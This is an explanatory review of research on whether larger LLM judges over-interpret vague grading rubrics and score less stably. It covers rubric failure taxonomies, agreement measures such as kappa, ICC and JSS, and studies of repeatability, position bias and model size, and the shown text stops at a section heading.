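# Do larger language models over-interpret vague grading rubrics, and are their scores less stable?

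## What the claim says and how a judge's stability is measured

A language model can be instructed to grade text, either by scoring an answer or by picking the better of two. Researchers call the model, together with its prompt, a judge. Developers use judges to compare other models because human graders are slow and expensive. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) lists proposals to use them for other tasks too, such as peer review, grading student assignments, hate-speech moderation and hiring.

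The instructions often contain a rubric, the written standard the judge should apply. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that separate graders can check independently and reproducibly. Depending on the rubric, the judge may give one overall mark (holistic), a mark on each of several dimensions (analytic), or a series of yes/no answers (atomic).

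Not every rubric meets that definition. Suppose the question is how to reset a home router. A vague rubric might read: "The answer is helpful. Score 1 to 5." A specific one might read: "Start at 1. Add one point each if the answer gives the location of the reset button, gives the time to hold it down, warns that a reset erases saved settings, and describes the light that shows the reset has finished." An answer with everything except the warning gets a 4 under the specific rubric. Under the vague one, a grader could correctly give it a 5, because the reader will end up with a working router, or a 3, because the reader will lose the saved settings without warning.

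A larger judge has more background knowledge and could use more of it to decide what "helpful" requires. Over-interpretation here means adding requirements or allowances that the rubric does not state. If larger judges do this more, different models will apply the same rubric differently, and scores will change whenever someone upgrades the judge.

### What makes a rubric vague

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how rubrics go wrong. Its taxonomy, RIFT, has nine failure modes, derived from 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics. Two of the nine fall under ambiguity.

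Rubric language is subjective when it uses evaluative words such as "clear" or "professional" without any checklist, threshold, example or decision rule to anchor them. By this definition, a rubric that awards ten points for a summary that is "clear and sufficiently detailed" is subjective, but one that awards two points for declining a meeting and proposing another time is not.

Ungrounded verification is a different problem because it can occur even when the wording is clear. For example, the criterion "Totals are correct", applied to thirty invoices, is clear, but a grader without the correct totals cannot check it. Adding an answer key, a tolerance or a bounded checking procedure fixes this.

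The distinction matters when comparing model sizes because a subjective criterion requires the judge to supply a standard, while an ungrounded one requires it to supply facts. A larger model may have learned more of those facts, so a difference between sizes on "totals are correct" would not be a sign of over-interpretation. In practice the two kinds of criteria are hard to tell apart. Aich and colleagues planted known faults in clean rubrics and trained a simple classifier to identify them from numerical measurements of each rubric. Subjective and ungrounded criteria were among the few faults it regularly confused. Claude Opus 4.8 read the same rubrics directly and failed to identify any of the 60 ungrounded ones.

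Bundling criteria also leaves the score undetermined. If ten points depend on a summary being "clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise, and engaging", graders have no rule for scoring a summary that meets only three of the five criteria. Most of the other RIFT modes are faults other than vagueness, such as requiring five academic citations in a haiku.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies another kind of gap, which has no entry of its own in RIFT. Each criterion is exact, but the rubric has no rule for conflicts between criteria. In the paper's example, one travel answer names two options and mentions the cost, and the other recommends a single option in twelve words or fewer. Each answer meets two of the four criteria. The longer answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights and loses by the same margin under another, and the rubric permits both sets.

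Vague rubrics are harder to find in practice than to define. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) applied an earlier, eight-mode version of RIFT to medical rubrics and had five judge models look for faulty criteria. Their agreement on which criteria were faulty was between 0.08 and 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The same models agreed at 0.74 to 0.88 when grading answers. One model's judgment that a rubric is vague is therefore weak evidence, and the cleaner experiments start from a specific rubric and deliberately remove detail from it.

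### Three claims in one

In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write rubrics while a frozen Qwen3 model acted as judge, and they varied the judge's size from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Larger judges were far better at picking the preferred response. Accuracy on one benchmark was 22.1% with the smallest judge and 67.6% with the 14-billion-parameter one. Yet the best final model came from training with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge. Li and colleagues speculate that larger judges may be "more tolerant of vague or underspecified criteria", which would have put less pressure on the rubric-writing model to be precise.

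They did not test this, and their results support it only mildly. The final models averaged 69.3% with the judge of 1.7 billion parameters, 66.5% with 4 billion, 69.0% with 14 billion and 67.7% with 32 billion, so the average did not fall steadily as the judge got larger. In the same passage, they also conclude that larger judges interpret rubrics more faithfully. Tolerance also differs from instability, since a tolerant judge could fill the same gap in the same way every time.

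The full worry contains three separate claims:

1. Larger judges add more to a vague rubric than smaller judges do.
2. Larger judges give less stable scores.
3. The additions cause the instability.

Any of these could be true without the next. A large judge might add to the rubric by deducting a point for the missing router warning, but do so every time, so its scores would be stable. A small judge's scores might vary because it loses track of long instructions, even if it adds nothing to the rubric.

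Additions to the rubric might show up as drift across model sizes, a systematic change in leniency when a larger judge grades the same answers under the same rubric. Drift alone is ambiguous, because a larger judge may score lower simply by catching errors that a smaller one missed. Written justifications that cite criteria absent from the rubric would be stronger evidence, although a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its score.

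Two groups of researchers avoid relying on stated reasons. Pan and colleagues look for cases where the rubric leaves the winner undetermined and the judge names one anyway without declaring the extra premise it needed. They call this silent value completion, and they are explicit that the term describes the verdict and implies nothing about the model's internal reasoning or intent. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, have the judge score each criterion separately and then give an overall verdict. They fit the verdict as a function of the criterion scores,

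$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $o_i$ is the verdict on comparison $i$ and $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$. They also fit a version with squared and interaction terms, and take the better fit. The share of variance explained is the judge's "schematic adherence". A low value means that something other than the listed criteria moves the verdict. That something could be an unlisted requirement, but it could equally be noise, so the measure can raise a suspicion of over-interpretation without confirming it.

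Testing whether vague wording causes larger judges to score differently requires comparing the gap between judge sizes under a vague rubric with the gap under a specific one. Suppose a small judge averages 3.4 and a large one 3.9 on the same answers under the vague router rubric, but 3.2 and 3.3 under the specific one. The gap falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the vague wording caused about 0.4 of it. If the gap had stayed at 0.5, something other than the vague wording would have caused it. The same test applies to instability. If vague wording makes the large judge's scores vary more from run to run than the small judge's, that difference should also shrink under the specific rubric.

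*RubricEval* (2026) found that the gap between judges shrank when the grading procedure changed. Three judges scoring the same responses gave results between 55% and 80% when they graded a whole checklist at once without reasoning, and between 62% and 74% when they graded one item at a time and reasoned first. But the rubric's wording stayed the same, and the three judges came from different model lines.

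A proper test would use several sizes of model from one family and a vague and a specific version of the same rubric, and have each model score the same answers several times under both versions. No study found so far does this, and none tests all three claims together.

### Four things "stable" can mean

The claim about instability is also less definite than it looks, because researchers use the word for at least four properties.

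Repeat stability is how often a judge gives the same score when the identical prompt is run again. Scores can differ between runs because models choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports that smaller judges gave more consistent verdicts. One hypothesis it offers is that larger models keep more randomness even at near-deterministic settings. If so, the rubric's wording would not explain the difference in consistency.

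Rewording stability is how often the score stays the same when the instructions are reworded without changing their meaning. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tests something similar by reversing the numbering of the score levels while keeping each level's definition. It counts only the disagreement that exceeds the judge's ordinary run-to-run noise, because otherwise a judge with poor repeat stability would also appear sensitive to wording. Larger size can also improve one kind of stability while reducing another. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), larger judges kept their verdicts when the order of the reference answers in the prompt changed, while most smaller ones were more sensitive to it.

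Stability across judges is how little scores change when a different model does the grading. *ComplexIF* (2026) had three judges grade the same saved responses from 14 models, and the average pass rate ranged from 61.2% under GPT-5.5 to 68.1% under Claude Opus 4.6. That gap would have remained even if each judge gave identical scores every time it graded the same response.

Another measure is agreement with human scores, which depends partly on what the humans knew. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that raters of ELLIPSE, a set of essays by language learners, may have had typical learner essays in mind. A judge that sees only the criterion text lacks that convention. The paper offers the judge's literal reading as one of several explanations for the poor agreement, and its data cannot separate them. Still, this possibility makes poor agreement weak evidence of over-interpretation,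 since a judge can disagree with raters because it added nothing to the criterion text.

### Percent agreement, kappa and the intraclass correlation

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of answers on which two sets of scores match exactly. It makes judges look more consistent than they are when one score is very common. For example, two judges that each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

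Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from how often each judge uses each score, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The two random judges above get 0.

*MA-Bench* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. When Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded 1,050 written briefs, it matched the original judge on 84.0% of 131,985 item verdicts. Kappa was 0.678, which implies about 50% agreement by chance. For the same two judges, the rank correlation between their average scores for the models under test was 0.94. This correlation is so high because a constant difference in leniency doesn't change a ranking, and the alternate judges were more lenient by a roughly constant amount. That difference doesn't matter when choosing the best of several models, but it does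 when applying a fixed pass mark.

For numerical scores, many studies use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between answers, as opposed to differences between graders. Arrange the scores in a table with one row for each of $n$ answers and one column for each of $k$ judges. The version called ICC(2,1), which Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, uses, is

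$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{M_{\text{answers}} - M_{\text{rest}}}{M_{\text{answers}} + (k-1)\,M_{\text{rest}} + k\,(M_{\text{judges}} - M_{\text{rest}})/n}.$$

Each $M$ is a mean square, a measure of spread. $M_{\text{answers}}$ reflects how far apart the answers' average scores are, $M_{\text{judges}}$ how far apart the judges' averages are, and $M_{\text{rest}}$ the disagreement that remains after allowing for both. Written as variances, the formula reduces to something easier to read:

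$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judges}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}.$$

The "2" means the calculation treats both answers and judges as samples from larger populations, and the "1" means it estimates the reliability of a single score, not of an average. This form measures absolute agreement, so it falls if one judge always scores a point lower than the others. The columns can be different models, repeated runs of one judge, or a mix of people and models, as in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026).

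None of these numbers is enough on its own, as a hypothetical example shows. A human has scored five answers on a scale from 1 to 5, and two judges each grade every answer twice.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge A, both runs | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Judge B, run 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge B, run 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

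| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement between runs | 100% | 60% |
| Kappa between runs | undefined | 0.50 |
| ICC between runs | undefined | 0.92 |
| Exact agreement with the human (run 1) | 20% | 80% |
| Kappa with the human (run 1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| ICC with the human (run 1) | 0 | 0.95 |

Judge A gives every answer the same score, so its repeat stability is perfect but its scores carry no information about quality. Its kappa and ICC between runs are undefined because both formulas become zero divided by zero. Judge B's scores change between runs on two answers out of five but track quality closely. Its ICC is much higher than its kappa because both changes were by one point, and plain kappa counts a one-point difference the same as a four-point difference.

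Something close to Judge A appears in real data. Lin had six judges grade exam answers, including answers to six questions whose sources published no marking criteria. The ICC on those six questions was 0.466, against 0.94 or more on the rest, because the scores varied little between answers. Their standard deviation was 0.043, against 0.22 to 0.28 for other groups of questions. The judges did not disagree more without criteria. The gap between the highest and lowest judge averaged 0.080 of full marks, slightly less than on the questions with more detailed rubrics. Repeat variation was also the lowest of any group, and Lin notes that a judge that gives every answer 0.85 is very stable.

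A vague rubric may well make a judge's scores more repeatable rather than less, because the judge can give everything the same safe score. This would look like an improvement in a study that reports only repeat agreement.

### Size and other kinds of capability

"Larger" should mean having more parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. But people often use it for any model that seems more capable, which conflates at least four variables: parameter count, reasoning effort (how much working the model does before it answers), release date, and whether the weights are open or proprietary. Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep it fixed, while a proprietary model is available only through a company's service.

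Feuer and colleagues found that the listed criteria left 26.2% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained, and roughly 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning switched off. No statistical analysis of this pair can isolate the effect of size, because the two models have different makers and different training, and only one has open weights.

The usual remedy is a size ladder, which compares several sizes of model from one family and generation. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested a ladder of Qwen3 models from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters alongside a sequence of MiniMax releases from M2 to M2.7. The step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a robust gain in accuracy on two of four datasets. No later step did, nor did any move from one MiniMax release to the next. The paper calls the underlying problem evaluator-replacement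 ambiguity. When a score moves after a change of judge, accuracy figures alone cannot show whether the new judge is more capable, differently biased, or weak on a different part of the data, or whether the software parsed its output differently.

Reasoning effort is easier to separate from model size, since a user can change it on a single model. Lin found that changing it moved a judge's average score by at most 0.006 of full marks, but it did affect repeatability. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the small tier of its family, the standard deviation across repeated gradings fell from 0.080 at low effort to 0.038 at high effort. A researcher who ran a small judge at low effort and a large judge at high effort could easily mistake that difference for an effect of size. Lin's comparison of cheap and frontier tiers is also limited, because a tier is a product category and only a rough guide to parameter count.

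Sampling settings and model updates can also affect comparisons between open and proprietary judges. In *ComplexIF*, the open-weight judge and Claude Opus 4.6 ran at temperature 0, but GPT-5.5 ran at its default because it does not accept a temperature setting. Any difference in repeat stability between GPT-5.5 and the other two would therefore partly reflect the settings. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) notes that hosted models drift when providers update them, sometimes without notice, so a proprietary judge's scores can shift even when its name, prompt and rubric stay the same.

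## Grading the same answer repeatedly with the same prompt

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Tom Biskupski and Stephan Kleber, March 2026) provides the most direct evidence that larger judges are less stable. As mentioned earlier, it found that smaller judges gave more consistent verdicts. The difference is small, though, and may have nothing to do with how the judges read the rubric.

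### Biskupski and Kleber's five runs

The study began with 37 general-purpose models, five judge prompts and 534 labelled items in eight datasets. For six of the datasets, the judges checked for undesirable content, such as instructions for illegal acts or text that could damage a brand. For the other two, they checked whether two statements mean the same thing and whether an answer is true. One person labelled every item, and the judges always chose between two verdicts, such as harmful and not harmful.

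Biskupski and Kleber excluded most of the models before the repeat test. They first dropped seven that could not reliably produce output in the required format, then others that matched the human labels too poorly, ran too slowly, or had content filters that blocked the material. The remaining twelve ranged from Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B to Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o (B stands for billion parameters). Only one of the twelve had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results cover a few unusually good small judges and are weak evidence about small judges in general.

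Of the three remaining prompts, the basic one defines a violation in about a sentence, the second adds numbered rules, and the third adds worked examples to those rules. Every model graded every item five times with each prompt at temperature 0. The lowest agreement between runs for any model and prompt was 95.54%. Gemma 2 9B was more consistent than GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B.

Small and large judges can therefore differ by at most 4.46 points, the gap between that floor and perfect agreement. Binary verdicts also hide small changes, because a judge that moves between "slightly harmful" and "very harmful" returns the same verdict both times. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the ordering may not hold for current ones.

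If vague wording caused the variation, the one-sentence prompt should have given less repeatable verdicts than the prompts with rules or examples. Agreement differed by at most 0.37 points between the three prompt types. This is weak evidence against vagueness as the cause, because even the one-sentence prompt is fairly clear and the remaining judges were accurate enough that they probably found few items borderline.

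Before they mention the leftover randomness in larger models, Biskupski and Kleber assume that small models vary less because their simpler architecture and fewer parameters limit the variety of their output. They also suggest that proprietary models may vary more because of hidden design features. They tested none of this and call for further research. All of these explanations would apply equally to a perfectly specific rubric, and none of them involves over-interpretation.

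Larger judges in the study made better use of what the rubric stated. Extra guidance improved accuracy mainly for models with at least 32 billion parameters, with Qwen2.5 14B as an exception. Most smaller models did as well or better with a shorter prompt.

Biskupski and Kleber also audited the written explanations of three judges. Up to 98% of those from GPT-4o and QwQ 32B were of high quality, and the few failures came from interpreting the task differently from the human annotator. For Qwen2.5 7B the figure was 80% to 86%, and its failures were cruder, such as an explanation that contradicted the verdict. This fits the idea that a larger judge's remaining errors are errors of interpretation, but there were very few of them. The clearest case of judges adding to the instructions came from smaller models. Under the two more detailed prompts, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral NeMo 12B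 sometimes answered "somewhat similar" when the prompt allowed only "similar" and "not similar".

### Why verdicts change at temperature 0

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every candidate. Temperature $T$ changes those probabilities before the model picks one:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at temperature 1. If the two leading candidates have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the second wins 45% of the time at temperature 1 and about 12% of the time at 0.1. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text.

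That holds only if the computation gives exactly the same probabilities each time. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

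The resulting differences are tiny and change the output only when two candidate tokens are almost tied. But once one token changes, all the later text depends on it. When a judge writes an explanation before its verdict, as Biskupski and Kleber's prompts require, there are many tokens at which such a tie can occur.

Mixture-of-experts models can have a further source of variation. These models pass each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If the server limits how many tokens an expert can process per batch, other users' requests can affect which experts handle a given token. This could make some large models less repeatable than small ones, but the cause would be their architecture and how a company runs them, not how they interpret the rubric.

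Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, suggests that batching and rounding probably cause the variation at temperature 0, but does not test this. How a model is run matters at least as much as which model it is. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, ran open-weight judges on their own computer with software that gives identical output every time at temperature 0. They could not do the same with GPT-5.4 mini and nano, which have no fully deterministic mode. A judge of any size can give the same score every time if its user controls the whole computation, so comparing a local 9-billion-parameter model with a hosted GPT-4o also compares two ways of running a model.

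Many evaluations don't use temperature 0. The most common choices are 0.1 and 1.0, according to Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026) in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Some evaluations don't set a temperature. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined a safety-evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute that left its judge at the provider's default of 1.0, and borderline items flipped between pass and fail. Some models don't allow temperature 0. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 rejects requests that use it.

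### Other comparisons of small and large judges

A larger study found more mixed results on model size. For *Reliability without Validity* (June 2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 judges from nine providers and ran 17 of them three to five times on the same items at temperature 0. Reasoning effort can change repeatability, and they turned reasoning off or down where they could. The judges chose the better of two answers from MT-Bench, a set of chat responses with human preferences, and JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Norman and colleagues measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but can handle more than two runs.

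| Judge | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Repeatability, JudgeBench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Kappa with correct answers, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.192 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.915 | 0.125 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.978 | 0.038 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.974 | 0.004 | 0.875 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0.015 | 0.782 |
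| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.933 | 0.083 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.889 | 0.868 | 0.013 | 0.372 |

Qwen 3 8B, one of the smallest judges, was the most repeatable on both benchmarks, which seems to support Biskupski and Kleber. But the two comparisons within one family and generation showed the opposite pattern. On both benchmarks, GPT-5.4 was more repeatable than GPT-5.4-mini, and Claude Opus 4.6 was more repeatable than Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are product tiers, so they are only an approximate guide to size. Still, if larger judges were generally less repeatable, these comparisons should have shown it.

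*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compares two Qwen3 models at five temperatures. At the lowest, 0.1, the larger model was slightly less stable. The paper's index of unstable verdicts on pairs of answers was 0.160 on easy items and 0.405 on hard ones for the 30-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.123 and 0.379 for the 4-billion-parameter model. However, the larger model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token, so by that count it is the smaller of the two. Temperature had little effect. The 4-billion model's index on hard items was 0.379 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so random word choice explains little of the instability.

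Brocai and Becker tested two sizes from each of three model families: GPT-5.4 nano and mini, Ministral 3 at 3 and 14 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 at 4 and 12 billion. Each model judged every pair of texts twice, with the order reversed the second time, so the test measured sensitivity to order rather than stability under an identical prompt. The larger model was more consistent in five of the six comparisons between sizes, although the gap between the GPT models on one of the two datasets was too small to distinguish from chance. The exception was GPT on student essays, where nano kept its verdict 79% of the time and mini 73%.

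In the other dataset, the judges had to say which of two texts was "easier for students to understand", with no further criteria. Consistency rose with model size, from 79% to 84% for Ministral and from 22% to 76% for Gemma. If larger judges read more into vague instructions, and did so unpredictably, they would be expected to be less consistent on this task. None of these models is large by current standards, so the result isn't evidence about frontier judges.

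### Close calls and fine scales

The difficulty of the comparison has a much clearer effect than size. Brocai and Becker explain it with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength $\theta$ and sets the probability that text $i$ beats text $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}.$$

When two texts have equal strengths, each is equally likely to win. With a gap of 3, the stronger text wins about 95% of the time. Reversals on close pairs are therefore normal and do little harm to a ranking, but reversals on distant pairs are errors. On the readability texts, GPT-5.4 mini kept its verdict when the order changed on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. Across all judges and both datasets, a judge's consistency on distant pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well it reproduced the human ranking. Consistency on all pairs correlated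 at 0.56, which was not statistically significant.

Yagubyan's results fit this pattern. He asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini which of two answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions, at the default temperature of 1.0. On average, GPT-4o-mini departed from its most common verdict in 13.3% of runs, and GPT-4.1-mini in 13.9%. The medians were only 4% and 6%, because most of the disagreement came from a few questions. Each judge exceeded 20% on eight questions. The highest rate for any question was 56%, which is possible because the judges could also call a tie. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately.

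He also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so these figures combine randomness with sensitivity to order. In a follow-up with ten runs at temperature 0, they fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. If he kept shuffling, order could explain some of the remaining variation. Coding, writing and reasoning questions were the least stable, which Yagubyan attributes to more subjective criteria. But role-play, which is also subjective, was among the most stable categories, and with about three questions per category, the differences were not statistically significant for either judge.

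Single scores also varied across runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, and noise made up 44.7% of the total variance. That share would be lower with a wider range of answers, for the same reason that Lin's ICC fell when scores barely varied.

In two other studies, totals were stable even though some individual verdicts changed. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran a fixed version of GPT-4.1 twice at temperature 0 on the same pairs of answers to 500 prompts. The outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts, but the total moved by only about one point because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. In *ListQA* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B scored lists of facts five times at temperature 0.7. Between 86.3% and 89.9% of 9,045 items got the same score in all five runs, and the totals moved by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-OSS-120B was more consistent despite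 the higher temperature, probably because checking facts leaves fewer close calls than choosing the better of two open-ended answers.

Stability also depends on whether the model picks a category or gives a number. *S-GRADES* (Seuti and Ray Choudhury, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout grade a sample of student answers from 14 datasets three times each at temperature 0.1. When the models chose a category such as correct or incorrect, agreement across runs was about 99% for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini and 97% for Llama. When they gave a number, the average standard deviation was 0.032 to 0.053 points for GPT-4o-mini, 0.065 to 0.098 for Gemini and 0.186 to 0.391 for Llama, depending on the prompt.

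The paper concludes that numerical scores are less stable than categories, but it reports standard deviations for scores and percentage agreement for categories, which are not directly comparable. If one run in three differs by one point, the standard deviation for that answer is 0.58. Assuming every change was like this, GPT-4o-mini changed its score on roughly 6% to 9% of the answers it graded numerically. Its agreement on categories implies changes on about 2% to 4%. The conclusion therefore seems right for this model, although some scales ran to 60 points, and larger jumps on those would mean that fewer answers changed.

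These results can't reliably show how model size affects score stability. The paper lists Llama 4 Scout at 405 billion parameters, which is the size of an older Llama model, and its figure for GPT-4o-mini is only an estimate. All requests went through OpenRouter, which can send requests for an open-weight model to different hosting companies, and this may have added to the variation in Llama's scores.

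### The consistency–bias paradox

A judge can be highly repeatable because it applies the wrong rule every time. Norman and colleagues call this the consistency–bias paradox and define it as repeatability above 0.95 together with position bias above 0.10. They measure position bias by showing the judge every pair in both orders and taking the distance between the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first and 0.5, the share expected without bias.

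Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, met the definition of the paradox. Qwen had a position bias of 0.192, meaning that its favoured position won about 69% of the time. On JudgeBench, it reversed 37% of its verdicts when the answers switched places, and its agreement with the correct answers was the third lowest of the 21 judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as repeatable but had little bias, so the paradox does not hold for every judge. GPT-5.4-mini had very little position bias but the second-lowest repeatability on MT-Bench.

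Gemma 3 4B is an even more extreme case in Brocai and Becker's data. Its output was deterministic, so rerunning the same prompt would have given the same verdict every time. But it chose the same text in both orders for only 22% of the readability pairs. For the rest, it always picked whichever text came first. Repeating the prompt in a fixed order cannot detect this position bias, which is an unstated rule because no rubric includes a preference for the first answer. In both studies, the most biased judge was a small model.

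*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two open-weight models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, by having each grade 300 short responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100. The rubric listed five criteria and described five score ranges. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses and Qwen did so for 92.3%, so scores can vary little even on a 101-point scale.

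Nine people graded the same responses and agreed closely, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. The judges' correlations with the human average were only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen. LLaMA's scores were more repeatable than Qwen's, but they were 23 points too high on average, compared with 9.5 for Qwen. Because the two models are almost the same size, the study provides no evidence about larger judges. Tiwari also does not state the temperature. The study shows that a judge can apply an explicit rubric consistently, but in a way that almost none of the rubric's human readers would recognise.

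### What repeated grading reveals about reading a rubric

A simple model separates the two kinds of error. Let $s_{ir}$ be the judge's score for answer $i$ in run $r$, and let $q_i$ be the score that the author of the rubric intended:

$$s_{ir} = q_i + b_i + e_{ir}.$$

The term $b_i$ is the part of the judge's error that stays the same in every run, and $e_{ir}$ is the part that changes. The difference between two runs' scores is $e_{i1} - e_{i2}$, because $b_i$ cancels out. A consistent deduction for the missing router warning would be part of $b_i$, so no number of repetitions would reveal it.

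For the same reason, averaging many runs doesn't correct a misreading. Yagubyan calculated that one run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and that a majority of 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. On the less stable half of his questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs. But these figures measure agreement with the judge's own usual verdict, which may be wrong.

Repeated grading can detect one form of over-interpretation, where the judge fills the same gap in the rubric differently from run to run. Suppose a large judge treats the missing warning as a fault in half of its runs and ignores it in the other half. Its scores would vary between 3 and 5, and this variation would appear in $e_{ir}$. Rounding errors and close calls also contribute to $e_{ir}$, so the spread alone does not identify the cause. Identifying it would require the comparison described earlier, in which a small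 and a large judge both score under a vague and a specific version of the rubric.

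## Rewording instructions and renumbering scales across model sizes

Repeated grading cannot detect an error that a judge makes in every run, but rewording the prompt sometimes can. Suppose one prompt asks a judge to rate how helpful the router answer is, and another with the same meaning asks it to score the answer's helpfulness. If the judge deducts a point for the missing warning under only one of them, it is reading a requirement into that wording. If larger judges read more into a rubric, their scores should change more often when its wording changes. Rewording would not reveal a requirement that a judge adds under every wording.

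### Subtracting the judge's disagreement with itself

A score can also differ between two wordings because of run-to-run noise. To allow for this, researchers run the same prompt twice, measure how often the two runs disagree, and subtract that rate from the rate of disagreement between wordings.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, did this with 880 items and 25 judges from eight companies. Each judge graded every item four times, twice under each of two wordings. The Judge Sensitivity Score is the share of items on which two gradings match:

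$$\text{JSS} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(p,\,p') \in P} \delta\big(j(p),\, j(p')\big).$$

Here $P$ is the set of prompt pairs, $j(p)$ is the judge's verdict on prompt $p$, and $\delta$ is 1 if the two verdicts are the same and 0 otherwise. The effect of rewording is the score for differently worded pairs minus the score for identical pairs:

$$\Delta\text{JSS} = \text{JSS}_{\text{para}} - \text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}.$$

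A negative value means that rewording reduced agreement. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a summary the same coherence rating under both wordings 79.2% of the time and repeated its rating under an identical prompt 99.8% of the time, so its ΔJSS was −0.206. Neither percentage depends on whether the ratings were correct.

The subtraction works well for a judge that hardly varies on its own, but it understates the effect of wording on a noisy one. Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the probabilities that the judge gives an item verdict $k$ under wordings A and B. Two runs of A agree with probability $\sum p_k^2$, two runs of B with probability $\sum q_k^2$, and a run of A agrees with a run of B with probability $\sum p_k q_k$. Subtracting the average agreement between identical prompts from the agreement between different ones gives

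$$\sum_k p_k q_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(p_k^2 + q_k^2\right) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

A judge that always answers yes under A and no under B gets a result of −1 on that item. A noisier judge might answer yes 70% of the time under A and 30% of the time under B. Rewording reverses its usual verdict too, but its result is only −0.16.

Something similar happened when Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, software that sent it items in batches of fifty and did not let them set the temperature. Its repeat agreement on coherence fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and its ΔJSS shrank from −0.206 to −0.124. The model seemed less sensitive to wording only because its scores had become noisier.

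They therefore don't interpret results with repeat agreement below 0.90, which excludes 11 of 98. They chose this cut-off after noise hid the whole effect in a pilot. Under the formula, the expected difference can also never be positive, so a loss of agreement proves little by itself. They consider the size of the loss and treat anything below 0.02 as negligible.

### Vague criteria and wide scales

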